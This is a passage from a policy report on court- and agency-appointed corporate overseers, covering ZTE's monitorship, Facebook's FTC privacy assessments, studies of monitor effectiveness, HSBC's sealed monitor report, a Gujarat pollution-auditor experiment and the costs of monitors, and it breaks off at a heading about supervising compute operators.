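On 3 October 2018 Kinkeade found that the false statements had also violated ZTE's probation. Caixin Global's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018) reports that he extended Stanton's term by two years, to 22 March 2022, and gave him powers equal to the coordinator's. Stanton answered to the court and Howard to Commerce. Stanton was responsible for the first three audits and Howard for the remaining six.

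Having two overseers cost more and gave prosecutors a reason to leave problems to someone else, but some supervision would continue if one government body lost interest. Kinkeade later wrote that ZTE's cooperation improved after the 2018 violation, and that the monitor was then able to audit its businesses around the world.

By early 2022 Stanton had raised concerns that ZTE had not set up compliance programs at all its subsidiaries and affiliates, had not corrected improper exports of controlled items, and was relying on untested or flawed computer systems to control its exports. These concerns were central to the monitorship's purpose. But at a hearing that February, prosecutors told Kinkeade that they were not in a position to establish such violations, and that the matters were "very appropriate" for Commerce's coordinator. Although Kinkeade had insisted on running his own monitorship,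 he still needed prosecutors to bring him evidence.

### Probation ends despite a violation

Prosecutors did pursue another allegation. In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia had indicted the director of a ZTE research laboratory in New Jersey for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. He and a Georgia Tech professor had allegedly brought in Chinese scientists to work for ZTE on visas that required them to work at the university. ZTE was not a defendant, but it had promised in its plea agreement that neither it nor its subsidiaries would commit a felony during probation.

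In *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), Judge Kinkeade of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas found the allegation true. University door records showed that the scientists were rarely in the Georgia laboratory, and ZTE had paid for apartments near the New Jersey laboratory. The parent company in China had approved the expenses. ZTE argued that a parent is not responsible for its subsidiary's acts, but the judge held that ZTE had accepted that responsibility in its plea.

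Kinkeade nevertheless let probation end on 22 March 2022, its last scheduled day. ZTE had already paid the maximum fine, and it was unclear whether he could impose a new term beyond the five-year limit, as it had been for Judge Alsup with PG&E. Kinkeade thought a company in this position had little reason to cooperate, and said he had seen a "cavalier attitude" during the final year.

His view of ZTE's progress was mixed. The company had almost no compliance program in 2017 and now had one at the parent and every subsidiary it controlled, but he questioned how well they worked. He summed up its compliance record as "sometimes." The change of leadership had also achieved less than one would expect from the settlement. The departing executives had chosen their successors, many of the old executives were still involved in subsidiaries and affiliates, and payments that supported the visa scheme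 continued into 2019.

Commerce could have treated the visa fraud as a breach of its settlement with ZTE, which required the company to comply with the plea agreement. Six days after the ruling, Rubio (2022), then a senator, wrote to Commerce and the Justice Department to criticize ZTE's record. But Commerce does not appear to have activated the ban, since ZTE was still buying from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD in late 2025.

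### The bribery investigation

The coordinator's term runs until June 2028. His reports go to ZTE and BIS, and the agreement does not provide for publishing them, so outsiders know little about how well ZTE has complied since the court's monitor left.

In December 2025 The Standard reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle, or as much as $2 billion according to one source. ZTE confirmed "ongoing communications" with the Department (Rubenfeld, 2025, *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations*). It said it would defend its rights and had earlier claimed zero tolerance for corruption.

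Commerce was reviewing the same facts to decide whether ZTE had violated the 2018 agreement. The most recent act investigators had found dated from 2018, so the answer may depend largely on whether it came before or after the ten-year period began that June. Bribery is not an export violation, but it could count as a breach because ZTE promised in its plea to commit no felonies.

The possible payment is roughly one or two times ZTE's 2024 profit of $1.16 billion. Without a settlement, Commerce could bring back the ban. The sources expected any deal to need the Chinese government's approval, so ZTE's punishment could again become part of a negotiation between Washington and Beijing.

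## Facebook: privacy assessors over a running online service

The agency that supervises ZTE chose the company's overseer, but Facebook, now called Meta, has chosen its own outside reviewers since it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 over its handling of users' personal information. These reviewers, officially called assessors, do part of a monitor's job, mainly by examining and reporting on the company's privacy program every two years. Of the seven companies, Facebook most resembles a compute operator, because its product is software that changes constantly and it kept operating during the reviews.

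### The 2012 order

The FTC made eight accusations against Facebook, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020). One was that the company had misled users about their privacy settings and about how much of their information it shared with the developers of outside apps. The FTC could not fine Facebook for this, because the law it relied on carries no civil penalty. When a member of the public asked for one, the FTC (2012) replied that Facebook could face penalties if it later violated the order. Much of the settlement's value therefore came from the threat of fines for future privacy failures.

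The FTC issued the order itself, without a judge. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and Commissioner Rosch objected to settling on those terms (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, 2012). The trial judge in the Citigroup case raised a similar objection.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a written privacy program suited to its size and the sensitivity of the data it held. An assessor had to review the program after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook picked the assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in privacy work, and an FTC official could reject the choice. Each report had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they were suitable, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of users' privacy. The order gave no instructions for an assessor who could not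 certify this.

Facebook had to send the FTC only the first report. It kept the later ones and handed them over on request.

FTC officials had high hopes for these reviews, which they often called audits. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, predicted that Facebook would have to rebuild its business around privacy, as would Google, which had accepted a similar order. But Facebook's order required only a program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, points out that the FTC would have to prove in court that a program was unreasonable, with little agreement on what "reasonable" meant. This made the assessments more important, since they were the most regular source of evidence about the program.

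### How an assessment worked

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which followed a method that accountants call attestation:

1. Facebook's managers wrote a set of assertions about the privacy program and listed the controls that supported each one. By 2015 there were nine assertions and 61 controls, according to Facebook (2015).
2. PwC tested the controls by questioning employees, watching them work and inspecting documents. For the first assessment it spent fifteen weeks on site and held more than 65 meetings, according to Facebook (2013).
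3. PwC gave its opinion on whether the controls had worked, judged against the program that management had described.

This was a lot of work, but management had set the criteria. Gray, then a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thought such a review could become circular, because the assessor relies on management's assertion that the program is reasonable to certify it. She quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that it jumped over. In an example from another expert she quotes, an assessor checks whether a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a real auditor tries to set a weak one to see whether the system refuses it.

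It makes sense to start from management's assertions, because no laboratory test exists for privacy and managers know their own systems better than an outside accountant does. But Gray's best argument is that the FTC's privacy cases usually concern something a company has overlooked or failed to disclose properly. Managers can't write a control for a risk they haven't noticed, and may not want to write one for a practice they would rather not disclose.

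The assessments could also rest on thin evidence. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that PwC needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions under the accountants' standards, and that written policies often counted as evidence. An assessor might confirm that employees had attended privacy training without checking whether they followed it.

The clearest example of the problem concerns phone makers and other device manufacturers, which had to go through a certification process before Facebook gave them special access to users' profiles. In its first report, in 2013, PwC warned that Facebook had provided little evidence of checking what the manufacturers told it. Facebook replaced this control with one that required manufacturers only to agree to its data use policy, and PwC found no exceptions when it tested the new control in the next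 two assessments. The reports improved even though Facebook was now promising to do less. In June 2018 The New York Times reported that some manufacturers could retrieve information even about users' friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. Facebook argued that its 2012 order allowed this because the manufacturers were service providers.

FTC staff noticed a different weakness. Emails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018) show that staff asked in 2015 and again in 2017 whether PwC had examined the companies Facebook bought during each period. PwC sent its answers to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded them to the FTC. In 2015 PwC explained that the order covered only Facebook, so it had left out acquired companies that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. Volkswagen's monitor had a similar gap in coverage at Porsche.

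### Why PwC missed Cambridge Analytica

PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. PwC based this conclusion on the privacy program "set forth in Management's Assertion", a phrase quoted in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

On 17 March 2018 news organizations revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook data and used it to profile American voters. According to EPIC (2018), the data came from 87 million users, and the firm had collected it before PwC wrote its favorable report.

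Facebook's executives had learned of the misuse in December 2015, ten months into the period that PwC reviewed. They did not tell the affected users at the time, and CBS News could not tell from the published report whether they had informed PwC. The order did not expressly require Facebook to tell its assessor or the FTC about such an incident. Facebook did have to keep documents that called its compliance into question, but the FTC had to know enough to ask for them.

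PwC might have missed the problem even if Facebook had hidden nothing, because it was testing controls rather than tracing data. Gray criticized the FTC's assessments for failing to map the flow of consumers' information. The engineers at Millstone took a sample of systems and compared the equipment with the drawings. A similar review of Facebook would have picked some outside apps and traced the data they collected. It might not have revealed what happened to the data after it left Facebook's servers, but it could have shown how much was leaving and how little Facebook knew about its use.

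PwC's next report, by contrast, criticized how Facebook authorized app developers, vetted new products, trained employees and handled privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC could not complete the assessment, but wrote that if it had, it would have found the controls ineffective. So an assessor using this method could reach a damning conclusion. But PwC submitted the report in June 2019, 15 months after the scandal broke and while the FTC was investigating. Some of the failings probably existed in 2017, and PwC may have looked harder for them once Facebook was under scrutiny.

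Google's experience suggests that PwC's favorable reports on Facebook were not an isolated case. In 2012 PwC reported that Google had a comprehensive privacy program. The same year, the FTC took action against Google for violating its order, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. In both cases the public learned of a problem from journalists rather than from the assessor's report.

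Cost was one reason for the weak oversight. An FTC official had predicted that a review might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a small sum for a company of Facebook's size. William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to supervise companies "on the cheap". Vladeck told MLex that the FTC would probably write the orders differently with hindsight.

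### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 the government sued Facebook for violating the 2012 order and settled the case the same day. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations: misleading users about how much control they had over their data, misleading them about what outsiders could see, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. PwC had certified that program three times.

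Facebook agreed to pay a record $5 billion penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Its revenue was $16.9 billion in the second quarter of 2019, so the penalty equaled about four weeks of revenue. The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which also provides for the FTC to replace its 2012 order with a stricter one. The new order took effect in April 2020 and lasts for at least 20 years.

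| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Facebook, with the approval of an FTC official | Facebook, with the approval of a board committee and an FTC official; the Justice Department has the same right of approval |
| Basis for findings | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | The same, but no finding may rely primarily on management's assertions, and the assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient |
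| Conclusion | Certify that the controls work | Assess each part of the program and identify gaps and weaknesses |
| What Facebook must tell the assessor | Not specified | All material facts |
| Who receives the report | The FTC automatically gets only the first | The FTC and the Justice Department get every one |
| Misuse of data by outsiders | No duty to report | Facebook reports confirmed cases affecting 500 or more users within 30 days |

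When it announced the settlement, the FTC (2019) said that it could approve or remove the assessor, but the order gives it somewhat less power. An FTC official must approve the assessor for each assessment, but the removal clause covers only dismissal by Facebook, which requires the consent of a majority of the board committee. The FTC can therefore keep an assessor from doing the next assessment, but has no express power to dismiss one during an assessment.

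If the duty to report misuse had applied in December 2015, the FTC might have learned of the Cambridge Analytica misuse about two years before the public did. However, the duty applies only once Facebook has confirmed an incident, which gives the company a reason to investigate less thoroughly. It also covers only outsiders who break Facebook's terms. Facebook does not have to report sharing that its terms allow, even if they allow too much, as critics thought they did for device makers.

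The order also deals with privilege better than Volkswagen's settlements did, though only in part. The assessor cannot cite attorney-client privilege or confidentiality to withhold documents from the FTC, but Facebook may still withhold material from the assessor if it has a reasonable claim of privilege.

Facebook must now conduct a privacy review before it introduces or changes any product that uses personal information. If the product or change poses a material risk, Facebook writes a fuller report, and the assessor receives these reports each quarter. The reports give the assessor a much more current view of the company than a visit every two years could, but the assessor cannot stop a launch.

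### The board committee and Zuckerberg's signature

The order also created a privacy committee of independent directors. It meets at least four times a year and spends part of each meeting with the assessor, without managers present. A separate committee of independent directors recommends its members, so that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cannot simply appoint allies.

Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the company's privacy compliance officers must certify that the privacy program complies with the order in all material respects, and once a year they must certify that the company complies with the order as a whole. A false certification could expose them to civil and criminal penalties.

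The FTC's two Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it did not go far enough. The Hill reports that privacy groups and lawmakers from both parties also called it weak, saying it would create a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's core business model. The FTC defended the settlement in a fact sheet, stressing Zuckerberg's personal accountability and his lack of control over the committee and the assessor.

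The critics had a good point about incentives. The settlement did not change Facebook's reliance on advertising, which brought in nearly all of its revenue and depended on users' personal information. It also released Facebook's officers and directors from claims that they had violated the 2012 order before June 2019, so Zuckerberg became accountable only for later conduct.

Even that accountability is limited, because the order lets Zuckerberg rely on his own knowledge, on statements from employees who run the program, and on summaries of privacy reviews and incidents. He would be at legal risk if he knew that a certificate was false, but probably not if his staff had misinformed him. The assessor can no longer base its findings mainly on management's assertions, but Zuckerberg still relies mostly on them when he signs.

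### What the new assessor found

Facebook's new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, delivered its first report in June 2021. The report covered six months and was addressed to Facebook's chief privacy officer, with a copy to the board committee (Protiviti, 2021). Protiviti stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* describes a 230-page report that found the program's framework "appropriately comprehensive" but identified "substantial" shortfalls.

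That is more critical than any of PwC's first three reports. A likely reason is that the new rules require the assessor to list weaknesses, whereas the 2012 order asked for a certificate.

Outsiders still can't judge how good the review was. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the published version hides the details of the weaknesses and the number of documents Protiviti read and people it interviewed. In PwC's published reports, large parts of the test results were also blacked out. The FTC reads the full text and can act on the findings, but the public can't tell whether the agency should have acted sooner.

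### The FTC's attempt to control new products

On 3 May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta to show cause why the agency should not tighten the order again. The FTC alleged, based partly on Protiviti's findings, that Meta had not fully complied. Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) quotes the FTC's claim that the most serious deficiencies and the "sheer number" of weaknesses created substantial risks to the public.

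The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18 and to require users' consent for any future use of facial recognition. It also proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program complied with the order and had no material gaps. A law firm's critique, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), warned that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches".

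The proposal resembles the rule that kept Abbott from making ordinary formula until an expert had certified the plant. But Meta's existing services would have kept running, so the FTC could have enforced the freeze without anyone losing access to them. That makes the freeze a more credible threat than shutting down Facebook, and it would have given Meta a strong reason to fix its program quickly.

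The freeze would also have had serious problems. The words "new or modified" could cover security fixes unless the final order exempted them. The standard was demanding, because a large company's privacy program may always have some gap that a cautious assessor would consider material. Meta would still have selected and paid the assessor whose signature it needed, with far more money at stake than in an ordinary assessment.

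Meta objected that the FTC was treating an early progress report as a verdict. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) points out that the first assessment covered only six months of a 20-year order and found that the key foundations of an effective program were in place. The company said it had assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuilding parts of its infrastructure. In an April 2024 filing, Meta (2024) claimed to have addressed all the 2021 findings and cited the 2023 assessment as support for the program's design. Heavy redactions make both claims hard to check. Weaknesses are reasonable to expect in a new program, but the FTC had been waiting since 2012 for Facebook to build a good one.

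The dispute also concerns who may change an order the company agreed to. The FTC took its proposal to its own commissioners, under a law that lets it reopen its orders, rather than suing Meta for a violation. By 10 January 2025, the FTC's case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), listed a Commission decision on its power to modify the order. It is unclear whether the FTC has pursued the proposal since then. Unless the FTC has replaced the 2019 terms, Meta can keep releasing products while its assessor's findings are unresolved.

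## How effective monitors have proven

The overseers of the seven companies had very different powers, and the companies have had very different records since.

| Company | Who chose the overseer | Who could stop operations | What someone had to certify | What the public could read | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Abbott | FDA | The expert: that the plant had corrected every listed deficiency and complied with the law | The decree and some FDA findings, but not the audits | FDA cited violations in December 2022 and saw no need for action after five later inspections; workers alleged shortcuts in 2025 |
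| Millstone | Northeast proposed contractors, and the NRC approved them | The NRC | No certificate; the NRC weighed the contractors' findings and its own | The design reviewers' findings and Northeast's replies | Two reactors restarted; a later owner accepted a new order over design changes |
| PG&E | A judge | Nobody, in practice | No overall certificate | The monitor's final report and some of his letters to the judge | Fires killed 113 people during probation, by the judge's count |
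| Volkswagen | Prosecutors, from three candidates whom Volkswagen proposed | Nobody, under the settlements | The monitor: that the compliance program was reasonably designed and implemented | Three audits, but not the three reports he wrote as monitor | The last audit found no new violations |
| Boeing | Nobody in 2021; since 2025, Boeing proposes and prosecutors approve | The FAA | Boeing's executives: that the program meets the agreement's requirements | The agreements, but not the reports | A door plug blew out in 2024, and prosecutors declared a breach |
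| ZTE | A judge chose one, and the Commerce Department another | Commerce, by cutting off American supplies | ZTE's finance chief: its compliance spending | The judge's findings, but not the coordinator's reports | The judge found two violations of probation; a bribery investigation followed |
| Facebook | Facebook, subject to FTC approval | Nobody | Until 2019, the assessor: that privacy controls worked; since then, Zuckerberg: that the program complies | Redacted assessments | Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, and the FTC alleged further violations in 2023 |

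PG&E has the worst record in the table, even though its monitor was among the most independent and the public could read much of what he found. The greater hazard explains part of this, since a missed tree, unlike a missed export form, can burn down a town. The court's lack of leverage over the company probably mattered too.

Abbott and Northeast have better records, perhaps because a regulator could keep each plant closed. But the FAA could also have stopped Boeing's production, and workers there still broke the policy on removal records for years. So the power to stop a plant helps only if the regulator learns what is happening inside it. Seven cases, most of them famous because something went badly wrong, aren't enough to establish much more. That would require studies of many companies, which are scarce.

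### What the Justice Department knew in 2009

The Justice Department had signed 152 DPAs and NPAs by September 2009 but had no measure of whether they worked, according to *Corporate Crime* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Department also had no reliable count of them. When a House committee asked for every agreement since January 2003, the Department supplied 76, but GAO found 99.

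GAO suggested measuring whether a company commits another crime and whether it meets the terms of its agreement. Department officials doubted they could use the first measure. They weren't sure, for example, that a company should count as a repeat offender if it signs an agreement over commodities fraud and later pays a bribe abroad. One company official made a similar point about a single employee who breaks the rules at a large multinational. The Department also said it had neither the staff nor the mission to watch companies for years after an agreement ended.

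Officials were more comfortable with the second measure. One senior official thought the rarity of breaches showed that the agreements had helped companies reform. GAO knew of at least one company that prosecutors had taken to court for violating its DPA, and two whose agreements they had extended. But breaches would also appear rare if prosecutors seldom looked for them, and prosecutors declared Boeing in breach only after the door plug blowout. Meeting the terms can also be a poor sign of safety. PG&E largely met its wildfire targets but kept starting fires.

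Judges were not checking either. GAO obtained answers from 12 judges who had handled DPAs, and ten said the monitor had reported nothing to the court. Ten dismissed the charges after prosecutors or the monitor told them the company had complied, and described no check of their own. These judges weren't a representative sample, but their answers are what one would expect given the limits on judges' power over DPAs.

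The Department accepted GAO's recommendation to develop performance measures, but the debate over repeat offending has continued mostly without them. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that DPAs and NPAs do not prevent repeat offending, and points to large multinationals that have avoided prosecution more than once. These examples support a fair complaint about leniency but are weaker evidence that the agreements are ineffective, because a company with 200,000 employees has many more chances to break the law than a small one, and a list of repeat offenders doesn't show what they would have done after a conviction.

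### Fewer violations while the monitor is there

The most careful estimate comes from Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023). *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* uses Brandon Garrett and Jon Ashley's Corporate Prosecution Registry to examine 193 DPAs and NPAs that publicly listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019. Fifty-nine of the agreements required a monitor. The sample includes none of the seven arrangements in the table, because Boeing's came too late and the other six rested on convictions, court orders or agency orders.

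The researchers counted each company's violations in a database run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First, which records penalties from 47 federal agencies. They compared the change in this count at companies with monitors with the change at companies that had signed an agreement without one. This method removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as one group always having more violations.

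Companies with a monitor on site committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than companies without one. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

The effect is smaller in absolute terms than Gallo and colleagues suggest. They estimate 8 to 12 fewer violations per company by applying the percentages to the 46 violations an average company committed over 20 years, but the average monitorship lasted only 31 months. If violations were spread evenly, a company would commit about six in that time, so a monitor would prevent one or perhaps two.

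The researchers tried to find out why violations fell by measuring how often executives used words about ethics and compliance in the unscripted part of their calls with investors. Use of these words rose by 24% to 28% during a monitorship, relative to companies without a monitor. The study describes a decline after the monitor left, but its figures don't clearly show one. The estimated increase after the monitor left is slightly larger than the one before, but it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Executives may have kept talking about compliance while violations rose again. Word use is also a doubtful measure of a company's culture, because executives whose company has a monitor have an obvious reason to mention compliance to investors.

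Two other requirements, changing the board and changing accounting methods and controls, seem to have had more lasting effects. Companies subject to either had fewer violations even after their agreements ended, and there was no sign that a monitor added to this. This is useful but tentative guidance for anyone drafting a settlement, because when ZTE replaced its whole board, the departing executives chose their successors.

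### Why this estimate is weak

Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random. In the same study, companies that reported their own misconduct were about 20 percentage points less likely to get one, and companies with the largest payments were 33 to 42 points more likely to get one than those with the smallest. Monitors also came with other conditions, and about 78% of monitored companies had to change their boards, compared with 40% of the rest. Simply comparing companies with and without monitors would therefore mix the effect of monitoring with existing differences between the companies and the effects of board changes.

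Gallo and colleagues tried to account for selection by reweighting the sample so that the two groups resembled each other in size, payments and required reforms. The estimated reduction grew to between 25% and 32%. They also paired agreements whose compliance terms had similar wording, and got consistent results. They calculated that unmeasured differences between the groups would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to erase the effect. These results make it less likely that selection explains the whole effect, but prosecutors learn things from internal documents and meetings with managers that a statistical model can't capture.

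A more basic worry is that most of the violations in the study are not the kind the monitors were there to prevent. Nearly half of the monitors (27 of 59) were appointed after cases under the foreign bribery law, but violations of that law make up about 2% of those counted. Employment violations make up 37% and environmental ones 25%. A monitor who reviews payments to foreign sales agents has no obvious way to reduce chemical spills. Managers may become more careful about everything when an outsider is present, which is roughly the researchers' view, or something else may have changed at those companies at the same time.

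The study can count only violations that an agency caught and penalized, and a good monitor can raise that number by exposing more of them. At the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb, which signed a DPA in 2005, the monitor uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original case, and the chief executive lost his job. In a study like this one, such a discovery would make monitors look less effective.

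The study could also overstate the drop in violations if agencies inspect less when they know a monitor is present. Gallo and colleagues checked EPA inspections and found no significant difference. But among companies that the EPA had ever inspected, their estimate implies roughly 23% fewer inspections during a monitorship, which is close to the estimated drop in violations. That estimate is imprecise enough that the true difference could be zero. Inspections were also nearly as low after monitors left, when violations had gone back up, so reduced inspection probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, it could explain more of the drop than the study's summary implies.

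Serious fraud is especially hard to count. A study of this kind would have missed Volkswagen's diesel fraud for most of the years it lasted.

### HSBC's sealed report

Researchers rely on counts of violations partly because they can rarely read what monitors write. HSBC, for example, agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement that required a monitor. In April 2015 the trial judge, John Gleeson, had the government file the monitor's first annual report under seal (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). Hubert Dean Moore, who had an HSBC mortgage, then asked to see the report to find out whether the bank still had problems. Gleeson ruled in January 2016 that the public was entitled to a redacted version.

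HSBC and the government both appealed. Twenty-six media organizations joined a brief, described in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HSBC Bank v. U.S*, arguing that publishing the report would inform the public and discourage government misconduct. In July 2017 the federal appeals court in New York reversed Gleeson's order. According to Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), the court held that the report was not a "judicial document", because it had no bearing on anything the judge had to decide, so the public's right to see court records did not apply.

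This followed from the limits the same ruling placed on judges' power over DPAs. A monitor's report under a DPA therefore normally stays with prosecutors and the company.

There are good reasons to redact a monitor's report or delay its release, since it contains trade secrets and a detailed account of the gaps in a bank's controls would help money launderers. But these reasons don't justify withholding the whole report, and Gleeson had already allowed redactions. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*, HSBC itself disclosed that the monitor had found serious, continuing problems. The public couldn't read the 1,000-page report that explained them.

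Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking a typical corporate monitor's findings and judging its work, whereas anyone could check the findings at Millstone. Without such checks, it is difficult to learn which methods find problems and which mainly produce policies.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Much better evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and changed auditors' working terms at randomly chosen plants. Because the plants were chosen at random, the usual objection that overseers go to the worst companies doesn't apply.

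Gujarat's High Court had introduced the audits in 1996. Each year a highly polluting plant had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

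Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably made them up. The regulator only skimmed the reports because it didn't trust them, and the industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't using them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

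1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool at a fixed rate, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
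4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how well their readings matched those of the engineers.

Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system and found that 29% of audits there falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have looked suspicious.

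Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to make a false report of this kind, which brought the rate down to about 6%. Some auditors worked at both kinds of plant, and they reported more honestly under the new terms, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from hiring better auditors.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) at plants with the new terms relative to the other plants, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody could have punished the plants.

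Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy payments improved reporting further. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Under the old Gujarat system, as at Abbott and Facebook, the company selected and paid the reviewer. Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications and rotation rules alone don't fix that conflict of interest. An American accounting firm has much more reputation to lose than an auditor who sells reports for $200, so it is less likely to invent findings outright. A more realistic danger is that an assessor will accept a written policy as proof, as PwC could at Facebook.

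Monitors in criminal cases are somewhat better placed, because the government usually makes the final choice of monitor. But the company still pays them directly, and hardly anyone repeats their work the way the NRC's inspectors did at Millstone.

Of the four changes, repeat checks are the easiest to recommend but the hardest to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two lawyers who assess the same company's culture can honestly disagree, so their disagreement wouldn't prove that either was careless. Repeat checks would work best where the overseer tests something definite, such as a car's emissions on the road or whether a deleted account is gone. An agency that wants honest reports should therefore give its overseer as many definite tests as it can.

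### What monitors cost

Cost is the usual objection to monitors. *Someone to Watch Over Me* (Reisinger 2007) studied 28 Justice Department agreements and described monitors as secretive, costly and powerful enough to cripple a company. In 2009, companies told GAO that they were worried about monitors' fees and the scope and amount of their work. The Department let companies and monitors set fees by contract, and it had not made clear what companies could do about a dispute.

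Fees are rarely public, so Gallo and colleagues made rough estimates from press reports, legal websites and conversations with lawyers. They estimate that an average monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million in total, with one reportedly reaching $130 million, and that the monitor charges $1,500 to $2,000 an hour. A monitor working full-time at that rate for 31 months would earn $8 million to $10.7 million, and the rest of the total would go to the team of lawyers, accountants and consultants. These estimates may be too high because expensive monitorships probably get more press coverage than cheap ones.

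The total comes to about 2% of the average company's net income, but it is large relative to the penalties. The median payment in the sample was $17 million, so for many companies a monitor at the average price would have cost more than the settlement. This helps explain why managers regard a monitor as a second fine, although monitored companies tended to have larger settlements.

Monitors may also reduce innovation. After their monitors left, companies applied for fewer patents than companies that had never had a monitor, and the estimated market value of their new patents fell by 56%. The study reports a drop of 43 patent applications, although its regression figures seem to imply 43%. Both results are only weakly significant, and a company that has just been through a criminal investigation may cut research for reasons unrelated to the monitor. If the effect is real, a monitor could make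 managers too cautious about new products, which would matter most in a fast-moving industry.

Defenders reply that a monitor can save money by preventing the next scandal. Winston Taylor, whose lawyers have an interest in the answer, suggests that companies treat the fee as payment for expert help that lowers the future cost of breaking the law. This is easily true for a scandal as large as Volkswagen's diesel fraud, which cost the company more than $33 billion. A $50 million monitor would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a repeat by even a fifth of a percentage point.

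The financial argument for a monitor is much weaker in an ordinary case. The average payment in the sample was $95 million, so a $40 million monitor would have to reduce the chance of another such payment by more than 40 percentage points to break even. Nothing in the evidence suggests an effect that large. The better argument is that a monitor may prevent harm to people outside the company, such as infants, airline passengers or residents of a town below a power line. Penalties measure that harm badly, so a monitor can be worthwhile for the public even if it costs the company more than it saves.

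### Monitorships that ended early in the second Trump administration

In 2025 the Justice Department ended some monitorships early and, in a May memo, told prosecutors to pay more attention to cost. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reports that other monitorships were still in place six months after the memo.

Ending a monitorship early can make sense if the company has fixed its controls and would gain little from another year of interviews. The prospect of early release also gives a company a reason to fix them quickly. But if violations fall only while the monitor is on site, as Gallo and colleagues found, leaving early ends that benefit immediately. They also found that longer monitorships and monitors with prior experience were associated with more lasting improvements in how executives talked about compliance. That result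 comes from a small group of companies, and the researchers found no matching effect on violations.

The companies released early from monitoring could eventually provide new evidence, but it will be hard to interpret because prosecutors presumably released the ones they trusted most. If those companies stay out of trouble, their monitors may have finished their work early, or the companies may never have needed monitors.

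## Laws that could put a compute operator under supervision

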